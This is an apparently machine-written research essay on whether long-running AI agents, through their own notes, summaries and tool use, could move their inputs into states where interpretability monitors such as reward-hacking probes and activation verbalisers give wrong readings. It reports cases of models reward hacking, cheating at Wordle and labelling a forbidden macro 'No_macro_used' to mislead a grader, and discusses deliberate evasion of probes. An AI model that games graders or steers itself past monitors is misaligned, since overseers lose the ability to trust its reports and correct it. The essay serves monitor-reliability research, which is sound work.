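# Can a capable model steer its own inputs to where explanations fail?

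## The question, and the interpretability tools it concerns

Interpretability research tries to work out what a language model is computing by examining the numbers inside it as well as its output. Researchers build and check interpretability tools on text they choose in advance. AI agents, which are language models that use software to work through a task in many steps, complicate this because much of what they read late in a task is text they wrote earlier.

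Suppose a company has an agent translate a large program from one programming language into another, which takes most of a day. The agent can't hold the whole job in view at once, so it keeps notes in a file on what is finished, which tests still fail and what the user has agreed to, and rereads them as it works. Engineers monitor the agent with a probe, a small classifier they trained on the model's internal numbers to detect reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the task as intended. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes some probes of this kind that work in real time. The engineers validated theirs on short chats. At hour ten the probe's score is low, which is reassuring if the model's internal state at that point resembles its states in those chats. But by then the agent has written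 much of its own input, and nobody has checked the probe on input like that.

Could this influence carry a capable model into states where the tools no longer describe it correctly? This question is more pressing than it was a year ago, because reading an agent's notes and written reasoning is becoming a weaker substitute for these tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and gives this as a reason to inspect activations directly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models before release for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's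 *Technical primer* (2026) also describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers understand poorly.

### What the tools take in and put out

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *activation* at that layer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) writes the activations of a model $M$ at layer $\ell$ on an input $x$ as a table $H_\ell^M(x) \in \mathbb{R}^{|x| \times d}$, with one row of $d$ numbers for each of the $|x|$ tokens. A token's activation can depend on every token before it. Ten hours into an agent's task, the last row of the table may therefore contain information from the original request, the tool results and the agent's notes.

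A *probe* computes a number from one activation $h$. In the simplest case the number is $w \cdot h + b$, where training on labelled examples has fixed the direction $w$ and the offset $b$. Any number computed from activations in this way is a *readout*. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict when a web-browsing agent would hallucinate an action, meaning choose one that the page did not offer, such as typing into a missing search box. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers, and 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were hallucinated. A probe at layer 18, applied to the last token of the prompt before the agent had written anything, reached an AUC of 0.80, which means it scores a hallucinated action higher than a valid one about 80% of the time.

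An *attribution* method scores each part of a given input, or each internal component of the model, by how much it contributed to a chosen output. Some methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each part changes. Others corrupt a part and then restore it. Aghzal and colleagues added noise to different sections of an agent's prompt, which lowered the probability that it would write "Search", and then restored clean activations piece by piece. A single restoration raised that probability by up to 0.36 when the noise was in the list of available actions, but by less than 0.02 when it was in the task description.

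A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) approximates an activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, with nearly all the weights $f_i$ at zero. The result is a short list of active features and their strengths. A person or another model then names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Attribution can then trace an output to features instead of words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a case where Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered a sum with 491, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. An "ends in 91" feature, which the model had computed before it called the tool, outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

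An *activation verbaliser* is a language model that takes in an activation $h$, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and outputs a passage $z$ of ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) motivates this approach by pointing out that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs need interpretation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the verbaliser together with a second model that turns $z$ back into an activation $\hat{h}$, and reward the pair for making $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ small. The trained pairs recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. This objective doesn't require the passage to be true or even readable. To make it readable, they first train the verbaliser to write summaries, then penalise it for moving too far from that starting point.

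Some verbalisers, such as the models introduced in *Activation Oracles* (2025), accept activations along with an arbitrary question about them. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, an oracle receives an activation from 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the layers and is asked whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. Good answers may still be weak evidence about the model's internals. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from the text alone, as any reader could.

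### Faithful explanations, and three ways to be misled

An explanation is *faithful* when it matches what the model computes on the input being explained. Faithfulness therefore depends on both the tool and the input, while validation measures average faithfulness over many inputs.

Most of these tools are trained, so the inputs on which their explanations fail depend on how they were built. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, note that sparse autoencoders and probes need a learned dictionary or labelled examples before they can be used. A tool's *reference distribution* is the set of inputs on which researchers fitted and validated it. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), probes trained on one collection of tool-use episodes were tested on held-out episodes from the same collection, where they flagged about 258 of the 343 cases in which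 a model failed to call a tool it needed. The 75% detection rate therefore applies to inputs of that sort, and the study treats transfer to a different benchmark as a separate test.

An agent's inputs depend partly on its own earlier outputs, and inputs produced this way form the *self-induced distribution*. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the inputs a tool was built on and those it is used on, and a *failure region* is a set of inputs or activations on which a tool is not faithful. If a failure region contains one in a thousand short chats, a validation set of a thousand chats would include about one example, which engineers could reasonably dismiss as noise. The same region might contain a third of what an agent reads ten hours into a task. Good validation results rule this out only if we assume something about how the validation distribution relates to the self-induced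 one. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains that such an assumption is hard to defend for open-ended use, because inputs may depend on the model's responses and specifying a distribution mathematically does not make future interactions follow it.

The low score at hour ten could mislead the engineers in several ways, and each calls for a different repair.

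The tool may misdescribe the model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbaliser on text about Korean historical records, it produced the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Such false claims were common, though they usually stayed close to the theme of the text, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. Anyone can check a claim about the input against the input itself, but there is no comparable way to check a claim about what the model is planning. A tool can also misdescribe a model by leaving something out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports blind spots of this kind, limited to specific concepts, in fine-tuned oracles.

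The tool's label may also no longer fit what the tool measures. A probe still computes $w \cdot h + b$ correctly, but the word engineers attached to the result can stop describing it. Aghzal and colleagues found a probe direction that seemed to represent hallucination but was tied to the prompt's format. Pushing activations along it corrected 85% of the hallucinated actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones, but the direction lost much of its effect after a minor change to the way the prompt listed the actions. In the worst case, a high score comes to mean what a low score used to mean. One response is to stop relying on the score alone. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) estimates the risk of an agent's next action from a reward-hacking readout combined with the context of the decision.

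Finally, a tool may correctly report what a model believes when the belief is false. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, and this idea appeared before the prompt's one suggestive word, "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The verbaliser's explanation was sound, and the researchers later found the likely cause of the behaviour in training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. An agent that keeps notes can also give itself a false belief. If it wrongly records at hour three that the user agreed to drop the failing tests, it may drop them at hour ten in what amounts to good faith. A low score from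 a reward-hacking probe would then be correct, but the engineers would still have a program without those tests.

An input is in a tool's failure region only when the tool gives a wrong description or uses a label that is no longer accurate. A model's own mistake can do as much harm, but improving the tool will not correct it.

### Four conditions

A model can steer its inputs into a failure region only if four conditions all hold. Let $R$ be the set of inputs that the model could bring about through its own outputs, and let $F$ be the failure region of a given tool.

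1. The model influences its inputs, so that what it writes now changes which member of $R$ it meets later.
2. Failure regions exist: $F$ is not empty.
3. Text can reach them: $R$ and $F$ overlap.
4. Something moves the model there, so that it lands in the overlap more often than chance would put it there.

A model's influence over its inputs is the easiest part to grant. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) contrasts passive models, where each input is disturbed independently, with tool-using agents, where a shift at one step carries into later steps through the loop of action and observation. Aghzal and colleagues found a small example of this. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value earlier in the run, and when they scrambled the list of actions, it recovered the value from its own history. An attribution that credits the list with the decision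 is accurate at the start of such a run and wrong a few steps later, even though no one has changed the attribution tool.

The difference between a failure region existing and an agent being able to reach it is easier to miss. A researcher can add any vector to an activation and find places where a probe gives meaningless results. That is enough to establish condition 2 for activations, but an agent at work changes its activations indirectly, by writing text and receiving more text from other programs in response. Some activations may not correspond to any text, and others may correspond only to strings that no agent would produce while doing a job. An *adversarial input*, one found by search to make a model or tool give a wrong result, is better evidence of reachability because it shows that some input causes the failure. It is still weak evidence that an agent would find that input.

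### What could move the model there

*Drift* is gradual, unplanned movement of the model's internal state over a conversation or run. Notes accumulate, the model starts treating early guesses as premises, and the prompt grows beyond anything in the reference distribution. In principle, drift is straightforward to test by running a fixed model for a long time and comparing its readouts with an independent check on what it is doing. The readouts need not become less reliable. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven language models as monitors that read transcripts rather than activations, and found that two lost up to 39 percentage points between 2 and 64 turns while the other five held steady or improved.

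*Selection during training* requires a reward, but it too requires no aim on the model's part. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general phenomenon, in which algorithms change the distribution of their own inputs, and tested it in a very small setting. A learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero and is scored by squared error, so its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the variance $\sigma^2$ of the other disappears at the next step. This strategy adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected error per step and removes $\sigma^2$, so it lowers the total error when $\sigma^2$ is large enough. Training favors it only if some part of the process measures error over more than one step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not use the strategy. When an outer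 loop periodically replaced the worst fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best, learners could end up using it at high rates, though the measure of success had not changed.

Their vocabulary applies here too. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score, *revealed* if the training process would detect this given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. Where developers penalise a model in training for a high probe score, an incentive to enter the probe's failure region is present almost by definition. Whether training reveals it is an empirical question. *HackTrace* (2026) lists several requirements for a monitor used as a penalty, including that its scores stay meaningful as the model changes. It also reports an activation-based penalty that kept detecting coding shortcuts in the trained model's own output. Evidence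 about selection therefore has to come from comparing versions of a model, before and after training or with and without the monitor in the reward, rather than from observing one finished model for longer.

*Deliberate aim* requires the most of the model. It would have to represent something about how its activations are being read, and choose what to write in order to change that reading. Parts of this have some support. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists work from October 2025 with evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training run in which Claude Mythos Preview, told not to use macros, used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The verbaliser's output described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. But a grader that reads text is a much easier target than a direction in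 activation space, and the evidence for the motive comes from a verbaliser, the kind of tool whose reliability is in question.

A cleaner test would be to replace the probe with one that fails in a different region and tell the model about the change. If the model had reached the old probe's failure region through drift or habits left over from training, it should keep going to the same states. Only a model that was deliberately seeking states where the probe fails would have a reason to go to different ones.

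## How a model's outputs change its later inputs

A language model's weights are fixed, so only text carries information from one step to the next. Before each step, the software that runs the agent, called the *harness*, assembles the text, called the *context*, from which the model computes its activations. A model's influence over its later inputs therefore depends on which of its outputs the harness includes in the context, and on what people and other programs write in response to them.

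### Six ways back into the context

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and they always work from that text within the same step. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), thinking made up 46% to 68% of a Gemma model's output, depending on the workload, and 29% to 41% of a Qwen model's. Harnesses differ in whether they keep this reasoning in the context for later steps. The search agents that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* keep all their earlier reasoning, while Qwen3's thinking models can work from a history without it.

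In a conversation, the model's earlier replies come back word for word between the user's messages. The user writes those messages, but often in answer to the model, so the model has some influence over them too. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested how much the earlier replies matter by removing them. Response quality often held up, partly because 36.4% of turns in real conversations were largely self-contained. Keeping the replies sometimes did harm, by carrying errors and stylistic quirks into later turns. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) writes this as an inequality for tasks that a user explains bit by bit. If $U_t$ is everything the user has written so far and $A_{t-1}$ is everything the assistant has written, then on average

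$$p(\text{correct} \mid U_t, A_{t-1}) < p(\text{correct} \mid U_t).$$

Each reply contains the model's guess at what the user wants, and an early wrong guess stays in the context even after the user has given enough information to correct it.

With tools, the model writes the call and another program writes the result. The results take up far more room than the calls, and filled over 85% of the context by the end of Zhang and colleagues' search runs. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that tool results were also the largest share of the context, and a growing one, in real users' sessions with systems such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. So most of what a long-running agent reads may be text it did not write, which limits how far it can author its own inputs. It can still select them by choosing what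 to search for, which files to open or, in the translation agent's case, which tests to run.

Token counts may also understate how much the model's own text matters. Attention is the weight a model puts on earlier tokens when it computes a new one, and Zhang and colleagues found that their agents gave much less of it to tool results than to their own reasoning. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but harnesses also tend to delete the tools' text first. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) describes *observation masking*, which shortens old tool results and keeps all the agent's reasoning and actions. If results fill 85% of a context and masking removes nine tenths of them, the share taken up by everything else grows from 15% to 64%. Developers have a good reason to do this, since masking raised accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points in Zhang and colleagues' tests, though it hurt some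 of the strongest models.

Files and memory notes can outlast any context. Unless someone else edits them, the agent controls what they contain, and it often decides when to reread them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent can retrieve a flawed record of one task as an example for the next, then store the flawed result as well. Noise in an agent's starting memory made performance fall rapidly within 500 runs, even when the memory stayed fixed. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes the *propagation* of an error, where an old note affects later behaviour, from its *reproduction*, where that behaviour leads the agent to write the error into a new note. Once an error has reproduced, deleting the original note no longer removes it.

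Summaries probably give the model the most control over its later inputs. When the context is nearly full, the harness replaces older history with something shorter, a step called *compaction*. The replacement is usually a summary the model writes itself, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). The agent then sees hours of earlier work, including what users and tools wrote, mainly in its own words. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI build each summary on the previous one, so later summaries can lose more information but can't recover what an earlier one left out. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) examines a coding session in which a decision was lost during compaction and the agent then behaved differently. It also collects users' complaints that agents revive rejected approaches or act on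 plans still awaiting approval.

*CliffCompaction* (2026) introduces a method that discards the previous summary at every compaction, but reports that some knowledge still passes from one session to the next through the agent's behaviour.

Agents also write to one another. *Slipstream* (2026) describes systems that divide a task among sub-agents, each of which returns a shortened result. The main agent writes the request but influences the reply only indirectly, much as it does with a tool, except that here another language model writes the reply. If that model is a copy of the main agent, it may well share the main agent's mistakes, and its reply can repeat a mistaken premise from the request and look like independent confirmation of it.

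### The self-induced distribution and a bound on error

All six channels fit one formula. Let $c_t$ be the context at step $t$. The model samples an output $y_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)$, which may contain reasoning, a reply, a tool call or a note. The environment, meaning the users, files, programs and other agents, returns an observation $o_{t+1}$ and may change as a result. The harness then builds the next context:

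$$c_{t+1} = g(c_t, y_t, o_{t+1}).$$

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes an agent's run in much the same way. In the simplest harness, $g$ just appends the new text. In a harness that uses compaction, $g$ sometimes replaces most of $c_t$ with the model's summary of it.

Running this loop many times gives a distribution over contexts at each step. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when a policy $\pi$ has chosen every earlier action, and $d_\pi$ for the average of these distributions over all steps of a run. For a language model agent, the self-induced distribution is $d_\pi$ over contexts. It depends on the harness as well as the model, so changing the summarising prompt changes a probe's inputs even when the model and the probe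 stay the same.

How much worse can an explanation tool get when it moves to this distribution? Let $P$ be the reference distribution, $Q$ the self-induced one, and $e(x)$ the tool's error on input $x$, between 0 and 1. The *total variation distance* between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[e] - \mathbb{E}_P[e] = \sum_x e(x)\,\bigl(Q(x) - P(x)\bigr) \le \sum_{x:\,Q(x)>P(x)} \bigl(Q(x) - P(x)\bigr) = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

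The inequality follows from dropping the terms where $Q(x) < P(x)$, which can't be positive, and replacing $e(x)$ with its maximum of 1 in the others. So the mean error on the new distribution is at most the reference error plus the distance.

The distance can build up from small differences. Suppose that, after any given history, the agent's next turn has a distribution within $\eta$ of the next turn in the reference process. Imagine running the two processes side by side. While their histories match, we can draw the next turns so that they also match with probability at least $1-\eta$. All $T$ turns then match with probability at least $(1-\eta)^T$, and the distance can't exceed the chance of a mismatch:

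$$\mathrm{TV} \le 1 - (1-\eta)^T.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the bound is about 0.39. A tool with a 2% error rate on the reference distribution could then be wrong up to 41% of the time. After 500 turns the bound is 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing. Keeping it below 0.05 over 500 turns would require $\eta$ to be about 0.0001.

This is a worst case, and the tool could also do better on the new inputs. The bound is hard to use for the agent at hour ten. A set of short chats contains hardly any texts like a ten-hour run, so the distance between the two distributions is close to 1 from the start. Most of that difference may not affect the probe. The important quantity is how much probability moves into the tool's failure region.

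Suppose the failure region holds 2% of reference inputs, and the loop multiplies the odds of being in it by 20. The odds rise from $0.02/0.98 \approx 0.0204$ to about 0.408, a probability of $0.408/1.408$, or 29%. If the tool is always wrong inside the region and always right outside it, its error rate also rises from 2% to 29%. When the other inputs keep their relative proportions, the total variation distance is 0.27, exactly the rise in error, so the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions. A loop that raises the odds by only about 6% a turn multiplies them by 20 in 50 turns.

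### Compounding errors

A single step can change the odds of a behaviour by nearly as much. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how likely small models are to repeat a tool call that has just failed. With four possible actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the call and its error message were in the context, an increase in the odds by a factor of about 18. Most of the effect came from the call's wording. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the increase remained, while replacing the call itself with a description of the failure removed 76% of it. Deleting the whole attempt made exact repeats more common, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the mistake. All six models had under two billion parameters, and the effect of the wording weakened with size, so the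 results are weak evidence about the models that companies use for day-long tasks.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) formalizes the general problem for systems trained to copy an expert's actions. Suppose such a system makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert meets. If its mistakes did not affect what came next, it would make about $T\varepsilon$ of them in $T$ steps. But a mistake can lead to a situation the expert never met, where the system has learned nothing useful and may keep making mistakes until the end. The total number of mistakes can therefore grow as fast as $T^2\varepsilon$.

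Ross and colleagues point out that this quadratic growth does occur, and cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen from 2006 in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, that is about 9.4 mistakes instead of 0.5. Growth is linear only if two conditions hold. The system must have an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations it creates for itself, which is the reason to train it on its own runs, and it must be able to recover from each mistake, so that the harm is limited. A translation agent with a good test suite may meet these conditions for bugs that the tests catch. It is less likely to meet them for a false note about what the user agreed to, since no test checks that.

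The agent's mistakes compound because they affect its later inputs, which are also the inputs the probe is then applied to. The probe's own mistakes don't compound in this way if engineers only read its output, because the probe doesn't act.

Some language models show the same pattern. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the chat history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. This separated the effect of past errors from the effect of a long context. With a correct history, the largest models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy fell, so increasing model size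 did not prevent the effect, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. The task also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), performance held steady when the task was only to increase a counter by one each turn. These results are good evidence that not every long run decays. They don't settle whether probes keep working over long runs, because two histories can lead to the same correct answer through different activations.

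### Auto-induced distributional shift

A model can change its inputs without gaining anything from doing so. Krueger and colleagues call any change in inputs that a model itself causes *auto-induced distributional shift*. If a crash predictor trained on summer data is used in snow, the shift is not auto-induced, because the model didn't cause the snow. A working collision alarm does change its own data, by preventing crashes, and that change is welcome. A system that recommends articles changes its readers whether or not training rewards it for doing so, but the situation becomes worrying when training does.

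Their experiments look for the conditions under which training does this. Besides the number-prediction test described earlier, they used a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward is

$$R_t = \mathbf{1}[a_{t-1} = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_t = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets $-1/2$. The researchers set up their learners to maximise only the immediate reward, so a learner that works as intended should defect. Ordinary learners nearly always defected. But under the same outer loop as in the number test, many cooperated, especially when the population was large and the loop copied the best learners often.

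The outer loop may produce cooperation because it judges learners over several steps, which rewards investment in the future. But cooperation also appeared when the loop judged them on a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation was responsible. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation tends to occur alongside high rewards. They tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that did nothing but add up rewards over time produced cooperation only when it covered more than one step. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, had no outer loop, yet 10 of 30 learners came to cooperate most of the time, though only from a specially chosen starting point. This shows that a learner can pick up a habit of shaping its future inputs without foresight anywhere in the system.

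Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any investment. This brought cooperation close to its normal level, although it still reached 20% in small populations with a one-step interval. Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. There, showing an article increased readers' interest in that type, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner and changed readers' interests more. They also changed interests more than ordinary recommenders of equal accuracy, but only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before it can exploit the effect. Context swapping probably failed because the copies of the service diverged,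 so the best behaviour in one was no longer the best in another.

These are tiny learners, so I would not apply the percentages to language models, but the distinction between ability and incentive does carry over. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is supposed to reward actions for their later effects, so an agent trained this way has the incentive by design. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* mentions systems that use reinforcement learning to train a model to maintain its own memory. Such training favours notes that lead to good results when the model reads them later. The reward is for task success, so training would steer the model into a probe's failure region only if states there happened to go with success, or if the probe's score was part of the reward.

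In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) encountered auto-induced shift in a language model. They trained GPT-3 to summarise passages of a book, then summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Each new model had trained on summaries that a different model wrote, so its own summaries were outside its training distribution. The problem was worse later in a book and at higher levels of summary, though they did not measure its severity systematically. More training on the lowest level usually improved ratings one level up, and a model trained on only the first part of the process could already handle the rest, so the shift was not ruinous. A coding agent that summarises its own summaries is in a similar position, but its summaries can be checked against the original material only if the harness keeps the full log.

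### Performative prediction

If an explanation tool's output affects what happens next, the tool changes the distribution on which it will be judged. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest as a result, which makes default more likely.

They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution that results from using a predictor with parameters $\theta$. Its true cost in use is the *performative risk*,

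$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an example $Z$. A predictor is *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the distribution it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all.

A biased coin shows how the stable and optimal predictions differ. A feature $X$ is either $1$ or $-1$, and the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the prediction's effect on the coin. The predictor states the probability as $\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta X$ and is scored by squared error. If it ignored its own effect, it would choose $\theta = \mu$. The stable choice is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Take $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and $X = 1$.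 The stable predictor states a 75% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal predictor states 83%, while the true figure is 77%. Its average error is lower because it has made the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, even though its stated probability is wrong.

This result is uncomfortable for anyone who builds monitors, because a lower average error can come with less truthful readings. A reward-hacking probe is performative if the harness blocks the actions it flags, or if developers use its score in training. It is not performative if the engineers in the translation example only look at the score afterwards.

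Repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and a small change in the predictor causes only a small change in the distribution. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any of these conditions is missing. Even a stable predictor can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. The framework also treats $\mathcal{D}$ as fixed, so the same predictor must always produce the same distribution. An agent whose model changes with each release breaks that assumption. In *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows*, Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) let the population and the algorithm both adapt over time. They found in simulations that retraining against a population with opposing aims can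 split that population into separate groups, which an average error rate would hide.

### In-context reward hacking

An agent can also start optimising for a flawed measure of success while its weights stay fixed. *COBALT* (2026) calls this *in-context reward hacking* and traces it to papers from 2024, including work by Pan and colleagues. The model produces something, receives feedback and revises its work, and both the feedback and the revision become part of its context. If the feedback is incomplete or wrong, each round can improve the score while the work gets worse. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one model repeatedly revising its output for another model to grade, with the grade rising as the true quality fell. In an example from *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), an agent working from its own previous outputs makes its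 social media posts more toxic to get more engagement. *COBALT* gave coding models faulty test cases as feedback and found a considerable number of such hacks, even in the latest models it tested.

Once an agent finds a hack, it may keep using it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play runs of ten Wordle games, keeping their memory from game to game. They could cheat by finding the hidden solution. The models often needed several games to discover the cheat, but after using it once they almost always used it again. This doesn't prove that memory caused the repeated cheating, since some runs may have been more prone to cheating from the start. Wiping the memory after the first hack in half of the runs would give a clearer answer.

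Suppose the translation agent hacks a test at hour three, and the engineers' probe misses it because of something unusual in the context, such as the wording of the agent's notes. At hour four, the context still contains those notes, along with a record of a trick that worked, so another hack and another miss are both more likely. The probe could therefore miss forty hacks in a row for the same reason, even if a 2% miss rate measured on separate short chats is accurate for those chats.

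## How far text can move a model's internal state

Researchers often find weaknesses in interpretability tools through *activation steering*, which means adding a chosen vector, such as one that makes refusals less likely, to a model's activations as it runs. An agent can change its activations only through text, so the failures found this way matter for it only if text can also cause them.

### Activations that no prompt produces

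Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steered activations almost never match any activation a prompt could produce. Prompts are finite strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so they are countable, meaning they could all be put in a single list. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position, so the activations that text can reach are also countable, while the space around them is continuous.

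The theorem shows that if a model's initial weights and a steering vector are drawn at random from ordinary continuous distributions, there is zero probability that a steered activation equals the unsteered activation of any prompt at any position. This remains true after any finite amount of ordinary training.

The proof starts with one steered prompt and one candidate match, and measures the squared distance between their activations,

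$$g(\Theta, v) = \| r'(\Theta) - \tilde r(\Theta, v) \|^2,$$

where $\Theta$ is the weights, $v$ the steering vector, $r'$ the candidate's ordinary activation and $\tilde r$ the steered one. For common types of transformer, $g$ is *real-analytic*, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, much as a curve takes up no area in a plane. It is therefore enough to find a single case where the distance is positive. Setting $v = 0$ provides one, because Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation. A match with any given prompt has probability zero, and a countable sum of zeros is still zero.

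Researchers usually compute a steering vector by subtracting a model's average activation on one set of prompts from its average on another, rather than choosing the vector at random. The difference is a real-analytic function of the weights, so the same argument works. A researcher could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next.

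Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three small models, the largest with about a billion parameters. Their steering vectors either suppressed refusals or gave the model an "evil" persona. They used an algorithm called SipIt, which tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got back the original prompt, which the model answered in its usual way.

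SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so the researchers also tried longer prompts. They placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model refused much less often, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Even when the researchers had the model copy a steered answer word for word, its activations at those words did not match the steered ones.

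An agent may therefore be unable to trigger with text a failure that was found by steering. One version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training gave harmful answers in 91% of tests under steering, but in none under a simple text attack. The same attack worked 93% of the time on the ordinary version. Other text might have succeeded.

### Nearness and thresholds

The theorem is about exact equality, so it applies even to a random steering vector with a length of one billionth, although nobody would expect a shift that small to matter. By comparison, a real number picked at random is almost surely not a fraction, because fractions are countable, yet there are fractions as close to it as anyone likes.

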